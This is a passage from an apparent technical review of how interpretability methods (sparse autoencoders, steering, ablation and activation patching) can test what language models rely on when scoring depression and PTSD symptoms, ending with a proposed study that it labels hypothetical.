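Lee and colleagues consider three other explanations for their results. They accept that the models match patterns in their training text, and regard their own account as describing the mechanism behind the matching. That is reasonable, but people who write about depression mention its symptoms together, so a model trained on their writing would learn to connect the symptoms even if its computations had little in common with a depressed person's.

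Their answer to the idea that the models adopt a persona is less convincing. They object that "persona" is too loose a term to give testable predictions, but steering could still make a model play a depressed character, especially when the prompt tells it to describe its subjective experience. Researchers could test this by asking an unsteered model to answer as a depressed person and checking whether the same clusters and resistance appear.

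The last alternative explanation is that models stay coherent with what they have already written. Lee and colleagues reply that a history about one symptom is more coherent than a mixed one, so it should be harder to abandon. Most models with fewer than 4 billion parameters behaved that way, but larger ones did the opposite. This is their best argument, though it depends on what counts as coherent. With a mixed history, a model asked about self-esteem has four other answers about its view of itself in its context, probably all negative. A history that expresses guilt in reply to every question gives the model less to stay consistent with. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't cleanly rule out every alternative, and they don't claim that the models feel distress.

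The study shows that researchers can find directions tied to particular symptoms and use them to make a model write symptomatic text about itself, but a model's guilt score for a patient might depend on something else. Links between symptom features could make a model's estimates for unmentioned symptoms rise with its scores for mentioned ones, as GPT-4's did. To test this, researchers would have to steer a model while it scores a transcript.

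### Labels that don't match what a feature does

Lee and colleagues fixed their labels before training. Labels that researchers add afterwards can be misleading. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg found this in *The Pain Axis* (2026) when they looked for pain among the labelled features of Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 2 2B. They used 200 sentences, half about physical, psychological, social, moral or cognitive pain and half about other things, including fear, anger and harmless bodily sensations. They made 15 comparisons between kinds of sentence and kept the 110 features that stood out in at least three.

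None of the 110 features reliably tracked pain. Of the seven labelled "pain" or "pain and discomfort", only one was active, and only in one or two of the comparisons. Features labelled "pain and suffering" often encoded something else. Yet the models had information about pain, since they completed all 20 sentences about physical pain with the word "Pain".

Tagliabue and colleagues call this analysis preliminary. They suggest that pain may be spread over features with other labels, that it may lie along a direction the autoencoders don't isolate, or that the models may have no distinct representation of it. Their later results make the last possibility less likely. In all 25 models they tested, a difference-of-means direction separated pain from the controls in natural-sounding sentences, with an AUC of at least .91 on held-out sentences. A search for PTSD features could fail in the same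 way, so not finding a "flashbacks" feature wouldn't show that a model has no representation of flashbacks.

Even a feature with an accurate label can fail to activate on many examples of its concept. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, had a language model write new texts similar to those that activated each feature, then checked whether the feature was active on them. Of the 1,347 features they examined, which had high-scoring labels and came from a million-feature autoencoder, 82 were active on half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79 percent of a sample of the missed texts indistinguishable from the originals, so bad test texts don't explain the result.

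That is only about 6 percent of the features, but the researchers had already excluded rare features and those that often failed on shortened versions of their own examples. Larger autoencoders also did worse on average. A clinician shouldn't take an inactive "suicidal thoughts" feature as evidence that a patient has no suicidal thoughts.

### Features that change when training is repeated

An autoencoder's training starts from random numbers, and a different start can produce different features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random start. They paired the features of two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least .7. Some features that appeared in only one autoencoder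 had high-scoring labels, so a convincing label doesn't mean a feature will appear in another training run.

The share of features that recur depends heavily on the settings. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Lim, Dasari and colleagues, 2026) varied how many features could be active at once. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) varied the amount of training data. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (Sainsbury, Dong and Karwath, 2026) studied a small model of health records and called its individual features "illustrative rather than stable". The studies define a match differently, so small differences between the rows mean little.

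| | Model | Difference between runs | Features that recurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B | Random start | 30% |
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia-160M | Random start | 42% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 64 active features | Random start | 64% |
| Lim and colleagues | Pythia-70M, 256 active features | Random start | 3% |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 50 million or 500 million tokens | 29% |
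| Sainsbury and colleagues | Health-record model | Random start | 21% |

Autoencoders can reconstruct activations well without learning stable features. Ghosh and colleagues' autoencoders trained on only 5 million tokens rebuilt activations nearly as well as those trained on 500 million, but 2 percent of the features matched for the type in the table. In another type, the counterpart of a feature for cancer, disease and medical research was a feature for mathematical expressions, code and lists.

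The unstable features may matter less than these numbers suggest. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature had about a 75 percent chance of reappearing in another run, but most features reappeared either almost always or almost never. The unstable ones responded more often to surface patterns such as word fragments, and removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions. Together, they covered much the same part of the activation space in every run. So two autoencoders could both capture what the model represents about avoidance and disasters but divide it into different features.

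A study of PTSD scoring could train several autoencoders and follow up only the features that recur. One might be enough, since Lim and colleagues predicted which features were stable from measurements of a single run with an AUC of .87, though only in small models. Supervised training like Lee's ties each feature to a chosen symptom, which should make the same symptoms easier to find again. But Lee's twelve features could never reveal a cue that nobody had thought to label, and finding such cues is the main advantage of an autoencoder for clinical text.

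## Changing activations to test what a score depends on

Suppose researchers find a feature for avoidance that recurs in every training run. To test whether a model's PTSD score depends on it, they have to change the model's activations while it scores a transcript. They can add a direction to the activations (steering), remove part of them (ablation), or copy in an activation from another transcript (activation patching).

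### Three ways to change an activation

Lee and colleagues used steering to make models describe themselves as depressed. A test of PTSD scoring would measure how steering changes the patient's score. Adding a direction for avoidance to the model's activations should raise the avoidance score. But almost any large change to the activations will change the output, so researchers also need to try random directions of the same length. They should check the other scores too, since a direction that raises avoidance and dysphoria equally may only be adding distress.

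*Psychological Steering of Large Language Models* (Blas, Jia and Ferrara, 2026) steered 14 models towards personality traits. It defined one unit of strength as half the distance between the average activations for a trait and its opposite, then increased the strength until the text stopped being fluent. Traits rose roughly in proportion to strength, but steering towards one trait also changed others, in patterns unlike those psychologists expect in people.

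Ablation removes information. Researchers can replace a component's output with zeros or with its average over many texts. They can also remove only the part that lies along one direction, as in the earlier control for negative emotion, and let the model continue from what is left. The natural comparison is to remove random directions or other components of the same size. Zeros are risky because a component may never produce them in normal use, so the score may change only because the model is damaged. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for this kind of analysis, suggests zeros when researchers have no contrasting pair of texts.

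Ablation can also remove more than intended. Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues found an overlap between depression and sentiment, so removing the directions for sentiment would also remove part of what the model represents about depression. If a depression score then fell, the model might have relied on sentiment, or on the information about depression that was removed with it.

Patching replaces the activation at layer *l* and token *t* with the one the model computed for another text:

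$$h_{l,t}^{\text{destination}} \leftarrow h_{l,t}^{\text{source}}$$

In activation patching, the choice of the two texts determines the comparison. The texts can be identical except for one fact, and the inserted activation is one that the model actually produced. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) recommends patching over ablation in most situations.

### A patching example with two nightmares

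Suppose a World Trade Center responder says, "I have nightmares about the attacks most nights." A second transcript still includes his account of the attacks and differs only in that this sentence says "the divorce" instead of "the attacks". Both kinds of nightmare are distressing, but only nightmares about the attacks count as re-experiencing the trauma. A model that scores re-experiencing from 0 to 4, without writing a reason, gives the first transcript a 3 and the second a 1.

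Researchers run the first transcript and save its activations. They then run the second, overwrite one activation with its saved counterpart, and measure how far the output moves towards that of the first. The score itself is too coarse for this because it may not change until several activations have. They can use logits instead, the raw values a model computes for every token before converting them into probabilities. If *D* is the logit of "3" minus the logit of "1", then

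$$\text{share restored} = \frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{divorce}}}{D_{\text{attacks}} - D_{\text{divorce}}}$$

Let *D* be 2.0 for the attacks and −1.0 for the divorce. An 80-layer model might give these results:

| Patched activation | *D* | Share restored |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | 0% |
| At "divorce", before the first layer | 2.0 | 100% |
| At "divorce", after layer 20 | 1.1 | 70% |
| At the last token, after layer 20 | −0.7 | 10% |
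| At "divorce", after layer 60 | −0.7 | 10% |
| At the last token, after layer 60 | 1.7 | 90% |

The 100 percent is trivial because the transcripts differ only at that word before the first layer, so the patch turns the second transcript into the first. The other rows indicate that between layers 20 and 60, attention copies what matters about the subject of the nightmares to the last token, where the model computes the score. After layer 60, a probe could probably still detect "divorce" at that word, but the activation there hardly affects the score.

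The model might still be responding to an extra mention of the attacks rather than to what the nightmares are about. Researchers could test this by comparing "nightmares about the attacks and arguments about the divorce" with "nightmares about the divorce and arguments about the attacks". Both phrases use the same words, so a model that only counts mentions of the attacks would score them the same, and there would be no difference in the score to restore by changing activations.

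Patching also finds only the activations that depend on the difference between the two texts. The man has nightmares in both transcripts, so this pair can't show where the model represents nightmares. Replacing "nightmares" with "podcasts" in one transcript would show this.

### Sufficient and necessary activations

In denoising, researchers copy an activation from the attacks transcript into the divorce transcript to test whether it is sufficient to restore the higher score. In noising, they copy from the divorce transcript into the attacks transcript to test whether the activation they replace was necessary to keep the score high. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can disagree.

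Suppose a model detects nightmares and flashbacks separately, and then combines them according to one of two rules.

| The model gives a 3 if the patient has | Restoring only the nightmare signal | Breaking only the nightmare signal |
|---|---|---|
| Nightmares or flashbacks | Raises the score | Changes nothing, because the flashbacks remain |
| Nightmares and flashbacks | Changes nothing, because the flashbacks are missing | Lowers the score |

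A team that ran only one of these tests could conclude that the model ignores nightmares when it doesn't.

Some models also have backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones. In one study that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, the backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect. A small drop after researchers disable a component is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't matter.

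The choice of measure can also mislead. Adding 2 to a token's logit might raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. This is one reason Heimersheim and Nanda prefer logit differences, and *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also recommends them. But a patch that merely damages the model can increase the difference by lowering the logit of "1", and so appear to restore the "3". Researchers should therefore look at both logits separately.

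### Patching a patient's gender and race

In *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025) applied patching to clinical tasks in OLMo-7B-Instruct, an open model. They first prompted the model to describe fictional patients with particular diseases. Of the multiple sclerosis patients it generated, 94 percent were women, compared with about 76 percent of real patients in the United States.

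The researchers ran the sentence "The patient is Male" through the model, saved the output of one layer's feed-forward step at "Male", and copied it into the same layer at the last part of the disease's name. The copied output had little effect at its normal size. When they scaled it to at least twice that size, every patient the model invented was a man, and the text stayed fluent. An activation taken from "prostate" in a prompt about prostate cancer also worked. Race was harder to change because the model represents it at several words and in both early and middle layers.

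The task closest to symptom scoring used 1,000 hospital summaries of women with anxiety. The researchers replaced words that revealed gender with "patient", inserted an activation for "Male" or "Female" at the last token of the prompt, and asked the model whether the patient was at risk of depression. On average, it answered yes 3.5 percentage points more often with the female activation than with the male one. With activations for race, it answered yes 8.25 points more often for Black patients than white patients.

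The summary stays the same and both versions receive the same kind of patch, so the difference in answers can come only from the difference between the inserted activations. The size of the difference in answers is less certain because the researchers doubled the activations. When they instead stated the patient's race in the prompt, the gap was 4.3 points, about half as large, although they used only one wording for that test and four for the patches. The gap for gender was nearly the same with both methods.

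They also found that gender and race had small effects on where the model ranked the correct diagnosis in its list of possibilities, though they used one case for each comparison. The study didn't test PTSD or severity scores, but its method would suit them. Researchers could insert male and female activations into gender-neutral transcripts and compare the scores. This would help because nearly all the World Trade Center responders were men, so the accuracy figures from that study are weak evidence of how the same models would score women.

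### Steering a small model's depression assessments

Ravenda, Raballo and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating through the hidden embedding space*, steered Llama-3.1-8B to make its answers more accurate rather than to learn what they depend on. They suspected that a bias toward caution makes small models overestimate symptoms, and tried to correct this.

The researchers used Reddit posts that annotators had marked as relevant or irrelevant to each of the 21 items of the Beck Depression Inventory-II (BDI-II), a self-report questionnaire. The model had to answer 1 for relevant and 0 for irrelevant. For each item, the researchers paired training posts with both the right and the wrong answer, and recorded the middle-layer activations at the answer. The steering direction was the average activation for right answers minus the average for wrong ones. They added it at the last token of new prompts,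 with a strength they chose for each item using separate posts.

On the test posts, steering raised the number of irrelevant posts the model correctly rejected from 4,345 to 5,136. The number of relevant posts it recognised fell only slightly, from 849 to 830. Stronger steering reduced the number of relevant posts recognised to 696 and then 322, and steering in the opposite direction made the model misclassify far more irrelevant posts as relevant.

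The model became less inclined to answer 1 as the strength increased, which could happen without any change in how it represents depression. The way the researchers built the direction makes this quite likely. Only about 11 percent of the dataset's judgments were "relevant". If the training posts had the same mix, the right answer was 0 for 89 percent of them and 1 for 11 percent, and the wrong answers were the reverse. Let $e_0$ and $e_1$ be the parts of the activation that come from the answer itself. The steering direction then contains

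$$(0.89\,e_0 + 0.11\,e_1) - (0.11\,e_0 + 0.89\,e_1) = 0.78\,(e_0 - e_1)$$

This is a push from 1 towards 0, whatever the post is about. It would cancel out if half the training posts were relevant and half were irrelevant.

Activations recorded at an answer can strongly reflect that answer. Blas and colleagues trained probes on activations recorded after a model had answered "Yes" or "No" to a statement about its personality. The probes separated each trait from its opposite perfectly in every case, which the researchers attribute to the words "Yes" and "No". Without those answers, probes were perfect in only 0.6 percent of cases.

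Ravenda's steering improved the model's rejection of irrelevant posts more than it reduced its recognition of relevant ones. From the size of the test set, I estimate that the share of irrelevant posts rejected rose from 57 to 67 percent, while the share of relevant posts recognised fell from 86 to 84 percent. But a stricter cut-off for each item might have done the same. To check, researchers could leave the activations unchanged and require a larger lead for "1" over "0" before counting a post as relevant, choosing that lead on the same separate posts. If this worked as well, steering would have added nothing beyond a better cut-off. The study didn't compare steering with a stricter cut-off or with steering in random directions.

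The researchers also used the steered model to fill in the BDI-II for 80 Reddit users from their posts. It placed 39 of them in the correct one of four severity categories, more than it did without steering. The much larger Qwen 2.5 72B placed 37 correctly, and Kimi K2 43. But 34 of the 80 users had severe depression, so labeling every user severe would have been correct for 34. Steering may be a way to improve a small model without much computation, but these results don't show that the model's answers depend on a representation of depression.

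### Hazards that a probe detects and a model misses

The next two studies tried to correct clinical errors by changing activations, and mostly failed. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave two models 400 patient messages and case descriptions, 144 of which contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The models had to classify whether the patient needed urgent action. Qwen 2.5 7B detected 65 of the hazards (45 percent), but a linear probe on its activations distinguished hazardous from benign cases with an AUC of .982.

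The researchers tried four ways to use this internal information to correct the missed hazards. One used Steerling-8B, a model built to pass its computations through 33,732 labelled concepts that researchers can switch on or off. The other three used Qwen. The table shows the best result for each method and one comparison with random concepts.

| Change | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
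|---|---|---|
| Steerling: switch off concepts related to the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling: switch off random concepts | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 autoencoder features linked to hazards | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a direction at layer 22 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: add a direction at layer 23 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

The last two rows are both forms of steering, although the paper calls the first "activation patching". In each, the researchers added the average difference between the activations for detected and missed hazards. At low strength, this corrected no more missed hazards than it lost detected ones, and a random direction did about as well. At a higher strength, the layer 23 direction had a net gain of 10 cases, while a random direction had a net loss of 6. The layer 23 direction therefore had some specific effect, but even the best version left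 76 percent of the missed hazards uncorrected.

Basu and colleagues explain the failures differently for each method. Steerling's concepts were almost all close to zero, so changing them had little effect on the output. For the autoencoder, they suggest that later layers compensated for the change. For the added directions, they suggest that the decision to recommend urgent action depends on several factors, and that a single direction captures only some of them.

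The autoencoder result is the hardest to interpret. Doubling the features' strength also changed nothing, nor did changing random features. Later layers might have cancelled every change, or the changes might never have taken effect. The researchers could have settled this by testing a change already known to alter the output. The autoencoder was also poorly suited to this test. The researchers trained it on only 62,662 tokens, and it described each activation with about 1,455 active features rather than a few.

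The gap between the probe and the model's answers is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers counted a hazard as detected only if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so they missed answers that recommended contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better set of rules raised Qwen's detection rate from 45 to 73 percent.

The probe may also have relied partly on where the text came from. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real patient messages. Labeling every physician-written case hazardous and every real message benign would give an AUC of .83. The probe's AUC exceeded .95 at every layer, including the first, where the model has combined little information across words. Testing the probe only on the physician's cases, which include 68 benign ones, would show how well it detects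 hazards when the source can't help it.

The steering results could also overstate how well steering works, because the researchers derived the directions from the same hazards they then tried to correct. They also report how steering affected the 144 hazards, but not how many of the 256 benign cases it turned into false alarms. Steering that made the model recommend urgent care in every case would correct all the missed hazards and lose no detections.

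### Wrong answers to medical exam questions

Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied a different kind of error in Llama-3.1-8B. The model answered each of about 10,000 medical exam questions ten times. Liu uses the term "overthinking" for wrong answers to questions that the model answered correctly at least six times. These errors are good targets for correction because the model can reach the right answer.

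A probe distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6 percent accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have reached 66.7 percent, so the signal is real but modest. Balanced accuracy, which weights both groups equally, was 62.3 percent. The abstract mistakenly calls the 71.6 percent figure balanced accuracy. Distinguishing overthinking from correct answers was easier, at 81.5 percent.

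Liu then steered the model in 29 ways, varying the direction, the strength and the number of layers. Each version changed activations by a fixed rule rather than learning a separate one for each activation. None reliably improved accuracy on the 1,273 test questions. The main version changed accuracy by −0.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from −2.8 to 2.4. Nine versions in Qwen 2.5 7B did no better.

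Unlike the autoencoder test in the triage study, this null result came with good evidence that the intervention could change the model's output. In the three versions Liu examined more closely, steering changed 38 to 56 percent of the answers. The same code also steered whether the model refused requests.

Liu's main explanation is that the direction for overthinking is entangled with the computation needed to answer the question. About 88 percent of it overlapped with a general direction between correct and incorrect answers, and steering along that shared part reduced accuracy by 12.1 points. Ablation supports this explanation, since removing the overthinking direction corrected 131 answers but spoiled 177, reducing accuracy by 3.6 points, while removing ten random directions raised it by an average of 0.3 points. Liu accepts that the direction might itself be necessary for correct reasoning,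 but under either explanation the model uses something that lies along it.

Timing may matter too. A probe that read the activations before the model began its answer was only 54.4 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent by chance. Most of the signal appeared while the model was writing, when it may already have been committed to a mistake. Also, a direction that marks an answer as probably wrong doesn't indicate which other option is right.

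A wrong severity score is either too high or too low. If a model consistently overestimates PTSD, steering its activations towards lower scores could reduce the error, but subtracting a constant from the finished scores would do the same without changing the activations. Steering would be worthwhile only if it corrected errors that differ between patients, such as mistaking ordinary grief for PTSD in some of them.

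Two alternatives had some success. A small network that learned to compute a different change for each activation raised accuracy by 2.8 points, correcting 140 wrong answers but making 104 correct ones wrong. Liu also trained a probe to predict whether each finished answer was correct. Among the 60 percent of answers that the probe rated most likely to be correct, 72.3 percent were right, 5.5 points more than among all answers. Basu and colleagues likewise suggest using a probe to flag cases for human review.

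### Present, used and adjustable information

These results separate three properties that are easy to confuse.

| | Test | What a positive result shows |
|---|---|---|
| Information is present | Train a probe and test it on new text | The label can be predicted from the activations |
| Information is used | Patch or ablate it, with a suitable comparison | Changing it changes the score |
| Information is adjustable | Change it, then compare scores with the reference in new patients | The change corrects more errors than it causes |

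A model can contain information it doesn't use, as when its last layers contain a count that has no effect on its answer. Even when a model does use the information, adjusting it may not help. Removing Liu's overthinking direction reduced accuracy, but shifting activations along it by a fixed amount did not improve results. Steering can also improve a model's output without showing that the model normally uses the concept, since Ravenda's gains may come from a change in answer bias.

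The model may therefore still use information about hazards, even though changing its activations failed to correct triage errors. The change may have been too crude, made in the wrong layer, or cancelled by later layers. To test whether PTSD scores depend on avoidance, researchers need a controlled patch or ablation.

A model may not need all the information it uses. Munigety (2026), in *From Correlation to Cause*, studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right name led the wrong one by an average of 3.73 logits, and ablating an autoencoder feature for the right name reduced that lead by about 0.7. But the model was still right on 98 percent of prompts after Munigety ablated 15 such features together. Features that responded more selectively to one name tended to have less effect on the output (*r* = −.56). Similarly,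 a feature that is active only when patients describe flashbacks might look important but contribute little to their scores.

Joshi and colleagues argue that researchers should match their claims to the kind of evidence they have. In their terms, steering shows that a direction is a "control handle". To claim that the model represents a concept along that direction, researchers would need further evidence, such as the same effect in other kinds of text and little effect on unrelated outputs. In a pilot review of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, they judged that about half could be read as stronger than the method supported.

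They also distinguish an average effect from a claim about one case. A patch might lower avoidance scores by half a point on average, yet not change the score of the man who takes the long way round. A clinician who wanted to know what determined his score would need a test on his transcript. Researchers would also have to say what they held fixed, for instance whether the model could write a new reason after the patch or had to keep the old one.

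*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (Zezheng Lin and Fengming Liu, 2026) lists three assumptions behind causal claims from patching. For the nightmares, the first assumption is that the patched activations include every route by which the nightmares' subject affects the score. The second is that the patch doesn't switch on a route that is normally inactive. The third is that the logit difference reflects whether the model treats the nightmares as a symptom of PTSD. Lin and Liu audited ten papers, and none had a section stating its assumptions.

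The second assumption can fail even when a patch has the predicted effect. In a 2024 study by Makelov and colleagues, patching along the expected direction changed a model's behaviour, but activating another direction at right angles to it produced the same change. A PTSD study could guard against this by also ablating the direction, because removing an inactive direction shouldn't change the score.

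Any such result applies only to the kind of text researchers tested. When Munigety reworded the prompts or used new names, the features often stayed active on the same kinds of text but had much less effect on the output. A symptom feature could likewise still respond to flashbacks in another clinic's transcripts but no longer affect the PTSD score. A probe or a list of active features wouldn't show this, so researchers would have to repeat the intervention on the new transcripts.

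## Combining performance tests and interpretability for a PTSD scoring tool

Kaliosis and colleagues end their World Trade Center study by calling for work that combines performance tests with interpretability analysis. Their comparison with diagnoses in health records shows how this could help. Llama-3.1-70B's PTSD scores had an AUC of .733 for a PTSD diagnosis, but also .683 for depression and .631 for anxiety. Many responders presumably have more than one of these diagnoses, so even a perfect PTSD score would predict depression to some extent, as would a score that partly measured depression. Comparing responders who have only one diagnosis would help separate these two explanations, but it wouldn't show what the model responded to in their words.

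### A proposed study of four symptom groups

The study described here is a proposal that no one has run, and all the results given for it are invented. It would use the open model Llama-3.1-70B to score re-experiencing, avoidance, dysphoria and hyperarousal from 0 to 4. A single total would be easier to test but would hide differences between patients. In a depression study that Zhu and colleagues cite, 3,703 patients who met the same diagnostic criteria had 1,030 different symptom profiles.

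The researchers would request each score separately and without a written reason, so that one score can't influence the next. They would also replace the whole-number score with an average weighted by the model's probabilities for the five possible answers:

$$\bar s = \sum_{k=0}^{4} k\,P(k)$$

If the model gives "2" a probability of .7 and "3" a probability of .3, the score is 2.3. Researchers can then detect changes too small to turn a 2 into a 3. Before they start, they would divide the patients into a development half, for making choices, and a test half, for the results they report.

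### Step 1: accuracy by subgroup and site

The researchers would first compare the tool's scores with PCL scores and, for some patients, with a structured clinical interview. They would report correlations, errors, missed cases and false alarms separately for each site and for groups such as women, patients with depression and people who speak English as a second language.

The World Trade Center data are not varied enough for this. Only about 100 of the 1,437 responders were women. If the model's correlation with the PCL were the same among them as in the whole group (.43), the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about .25 to .57, so the model could be much less accurate for women without anyone noticing. Narrowing the interval to about .10 on either side would take about 260 women. All the responders also answered the same kind of interview, so at least one new site should use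 a different kind.

### Step 2: transcript pairs that change one symptom

Next, the researchers would write pairs of sentences that differ in one symptom and as little else as possible. They would also write pairs that differ in a rival cue, which might affect the scores without being a symptom of PTSD.

| | Version with the symptom or cue | Version without it |
|---|---|---|
| Re-experiencing | Pictures of that day force their way into my head and ruin my evenings. | Arguments with my brother about that day ruin my evenings. |
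| Avoidance | I take the long way round so I don't see the site. | I take the long way round because of roadworks near the site. |
| Dysphoria | I gave up fishing because I don't enjoy anything any more. | I gave up fishing because the pier closed, and I miss it. |
| Hyperarousal | I sit facing the door in case something happens. | I sit facing the door because the other chair hurts my back. |
| General distress | The letter about my pension left me miserable. | The letter about my pension came on Tuesday. |
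| Mention of 9/11 | I was driving a truck on September 11. | I was driving a truck in the spring of 1998. |

Each symptom pair would go into the transcript of a patient who has symptoms in the other three groups but hasn't mentioned any from the pair's own group. The version with the symptom would then include symptoms from all four groups, which matters later because a score that starts at 0 can't fall.

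Clinicians who don't know the purpose of the edits would score both versions for all four groups. If an edit changed more than the intended symptom, the researchers would drop that pair or adjust what they expect from the model. For instance, intrusive memories that ruin someone's evenings might reasonably raise the dysphoria score a little.

The researchers would then run both versions through the model. If adding the detour to avoid the site doesn't raise the avoidance score, the model has failed an ordinary performance test, and there is no effect to trace inside it.

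### Step 3: a direction for each symptom group and rival cue

For each set of pairs in the development half, the researchers would record the activation at the last token before the score, take the difference between the two versions' mean activations, and scale it to length 1. The two versions share nearly the whole transcript, so the subtraction removes most of what made Zhu and colleagues' symptom vectors nearly parallel.

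No pair matches perfectly for distress, so each symptom direction will still contain some. With $u$ for a symptom direction and $d$ for the distress direction, the researchers can also make a version without the overlap:

$$u' = \frac{u - (u \cdot d)\,d}{\|u - (u \cdot d)\,d\|}$$

If the cosine similarity between the two directions is .3, the overlap is 9 percent of the symptom direction's squared length, and removing it changes little. If the similarity is .9, the overlap is 81 percent, and removing it may leave too little to test.

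*Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability methods, separates locating a component from changing it. Step 3 only locates candidate components, which may have no effect on the score.

### Step 4: removing each direction

To test for an effect, the researchers would set the activation's position along the direction to its average in transcripts without the symptom, *m*:

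$$h' = h - (h \cdot u - m)\,u$$

If the activation is at 5 along the avoidance direction and the average without avoidance is 1, this edit moves it back by 4. An activation already at the average doesn't change, so this edit is less likely to damage the model than setting the position to zero.

A later layer could put the information back, so the researchers would repeat the change at each one, using a direction computed for that layer. They would do this for the test-half transcripts that contain all four symptom groups, and record the change in all four scores each time. A model that uses each kind of symptom for the right score might give these average changes:

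| Direction removed | Re-experiencing score | Avoidance score | Dysphoria score | Hyperarousal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-experiencing | −1.1 | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| Avoidance | −0.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Dysphoria | −0.1 | −0.1 | −1.2 | −0.2 |
| Hyperarousal | −0.2 | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

The scores on the diagonal fall by 1.05 points on average, and the others by 0.14. A model that relies on general distress might look like this instead:

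| Direction removed | Re-experiencing score | Avoidance score | Dysphoria score | Hyperarousal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Re-experiencing | −0.6 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Avoidance | −0.4 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Dysphoria | −0.7 | −0.6 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Hyperarousal | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

Here the average fall is 0.65 on the diagonal and 0.54 elsewhere, so removing any symptom lowers every score. If the researchers repeated the test after removing each direction's overlap with distress, the falls in the first table should barely change, while those in the second should nearly disappear.

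Two rival cues and a random control complete the test:

| Change to the activation | Re-experiencing score | Avoidance score | Dysphoria score | Hyperarousal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove general distress, first model | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Remove general distress, second model | −1.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −1.0 |
| Remove mention of 9/11, first model | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random directions, either model | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

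Some of these falls in score are legitimate. Dysphoria includes unpleasant mood, so its score should depend partly on distress. Nightmares count as re-experiencing only if they concern the trauma, so the model needs to detect when a patient is talking about the attacks. But if removing the mention of 9/11 lowered the dysphoria or hyperarousal score, the model would probably be counting the mention itself as a sign of illness. Kaliosis and colleagues suggest that zero-shot models may rely more on general signs of PTSD in language than on details of a particular trauma, and could therefore work for other traumas. This row would test that suggestion.

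As a control, the researchers should move the activation as far along each random direction as they moved it along the symptom direction. In an activation of 8,192 numbers, the part along a random direction is typically only about 1 percent of the activation's length, so just removing that part would do almost nothing, and removing any real concept would have a larger effect. With 200 random directions, the average change should be close to zero for every score. If 95 percent of the individual changes lie between −0.2 and 0.2, only the diagonal of the first table stands out clearly.

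Models may be more sensitive to the directions in which real text varies than to random ones. For a stricter control, the researchers could use directions from pairs of texts that differ in something irrelevant, such as the make of the truck.

These interventions could have no effect, as happened when Basu and colleagues raised autoencoder features in their hazard study. The researchers should first confirm that their code can change a score, for instance by adding a direction that makes the model more likely to answer "4". If that works and the symptom directions still don't change the score, the result is inconclusive, because the model might represent avoidance in a way that a single direction doesn't capture.

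### Step 5: a new population

Finally, the researchers would repeat the study with different patients, such as women who survived an assault, and replace the mention of 9/11 with a mention of the assault. They would first use the old directions unchanged, then find new ones.

If removing the old directions still lowers the right scores, the model is using similar information in both groups. If only removing the new ones does, the model still uses the symptoms but represents them differently in these transcripts. If accuracy falls and removing distress now lowers every score, the model's reliance on distress is a likely reason for the fall, which an accuracy test alone would not have revealed.

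### Four combinations of results and what a clinic could do

Internals are "as expected" in the following table if each symptom direction mainly affects its own score and the rival cues have little effect beyond what clinicians consider reasonable. The researchers would have to set thresholds for this and for good accuracy before seeing the results.

| Accuracy | Internals | Likely meaning | Clinical decision |
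|---|---|---|---|
| Good | As expected | The scores seem to track the intended symptoms in these patients | Use the scores to help decide who gets an interview soonest, and keep checking them |
| Good | Not as expected | The model relies on something that goes with PTSD here but might not elsewhere | Don't record the scores as PTSD severity; use them only for local forecasts that the clinic has tested |
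| Poor | As expected | The model uses the right symptoms but lacks information or uses the scale badly | Rescale the scores or ask patients more direct questions, then test again |
| Poor | Not as expected | There is little reason to trust the scores | Don't use the tool |

A clinic that looked only at accuracy would treat the first two rows alike. The hypothetical scorer that tracks only distress belongs in the second row.

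Unexpected internal representations don't prove that a model is wrong. It might have found a valid sign of PTSD that clinicians overlook, such as telling the story out of order. To find out, researchers would compare the model's scores with diagnostic interviews in patients who show the sign but few ordinary symptoms, and in patients who have many ordinary symptoms but don't show the sign.

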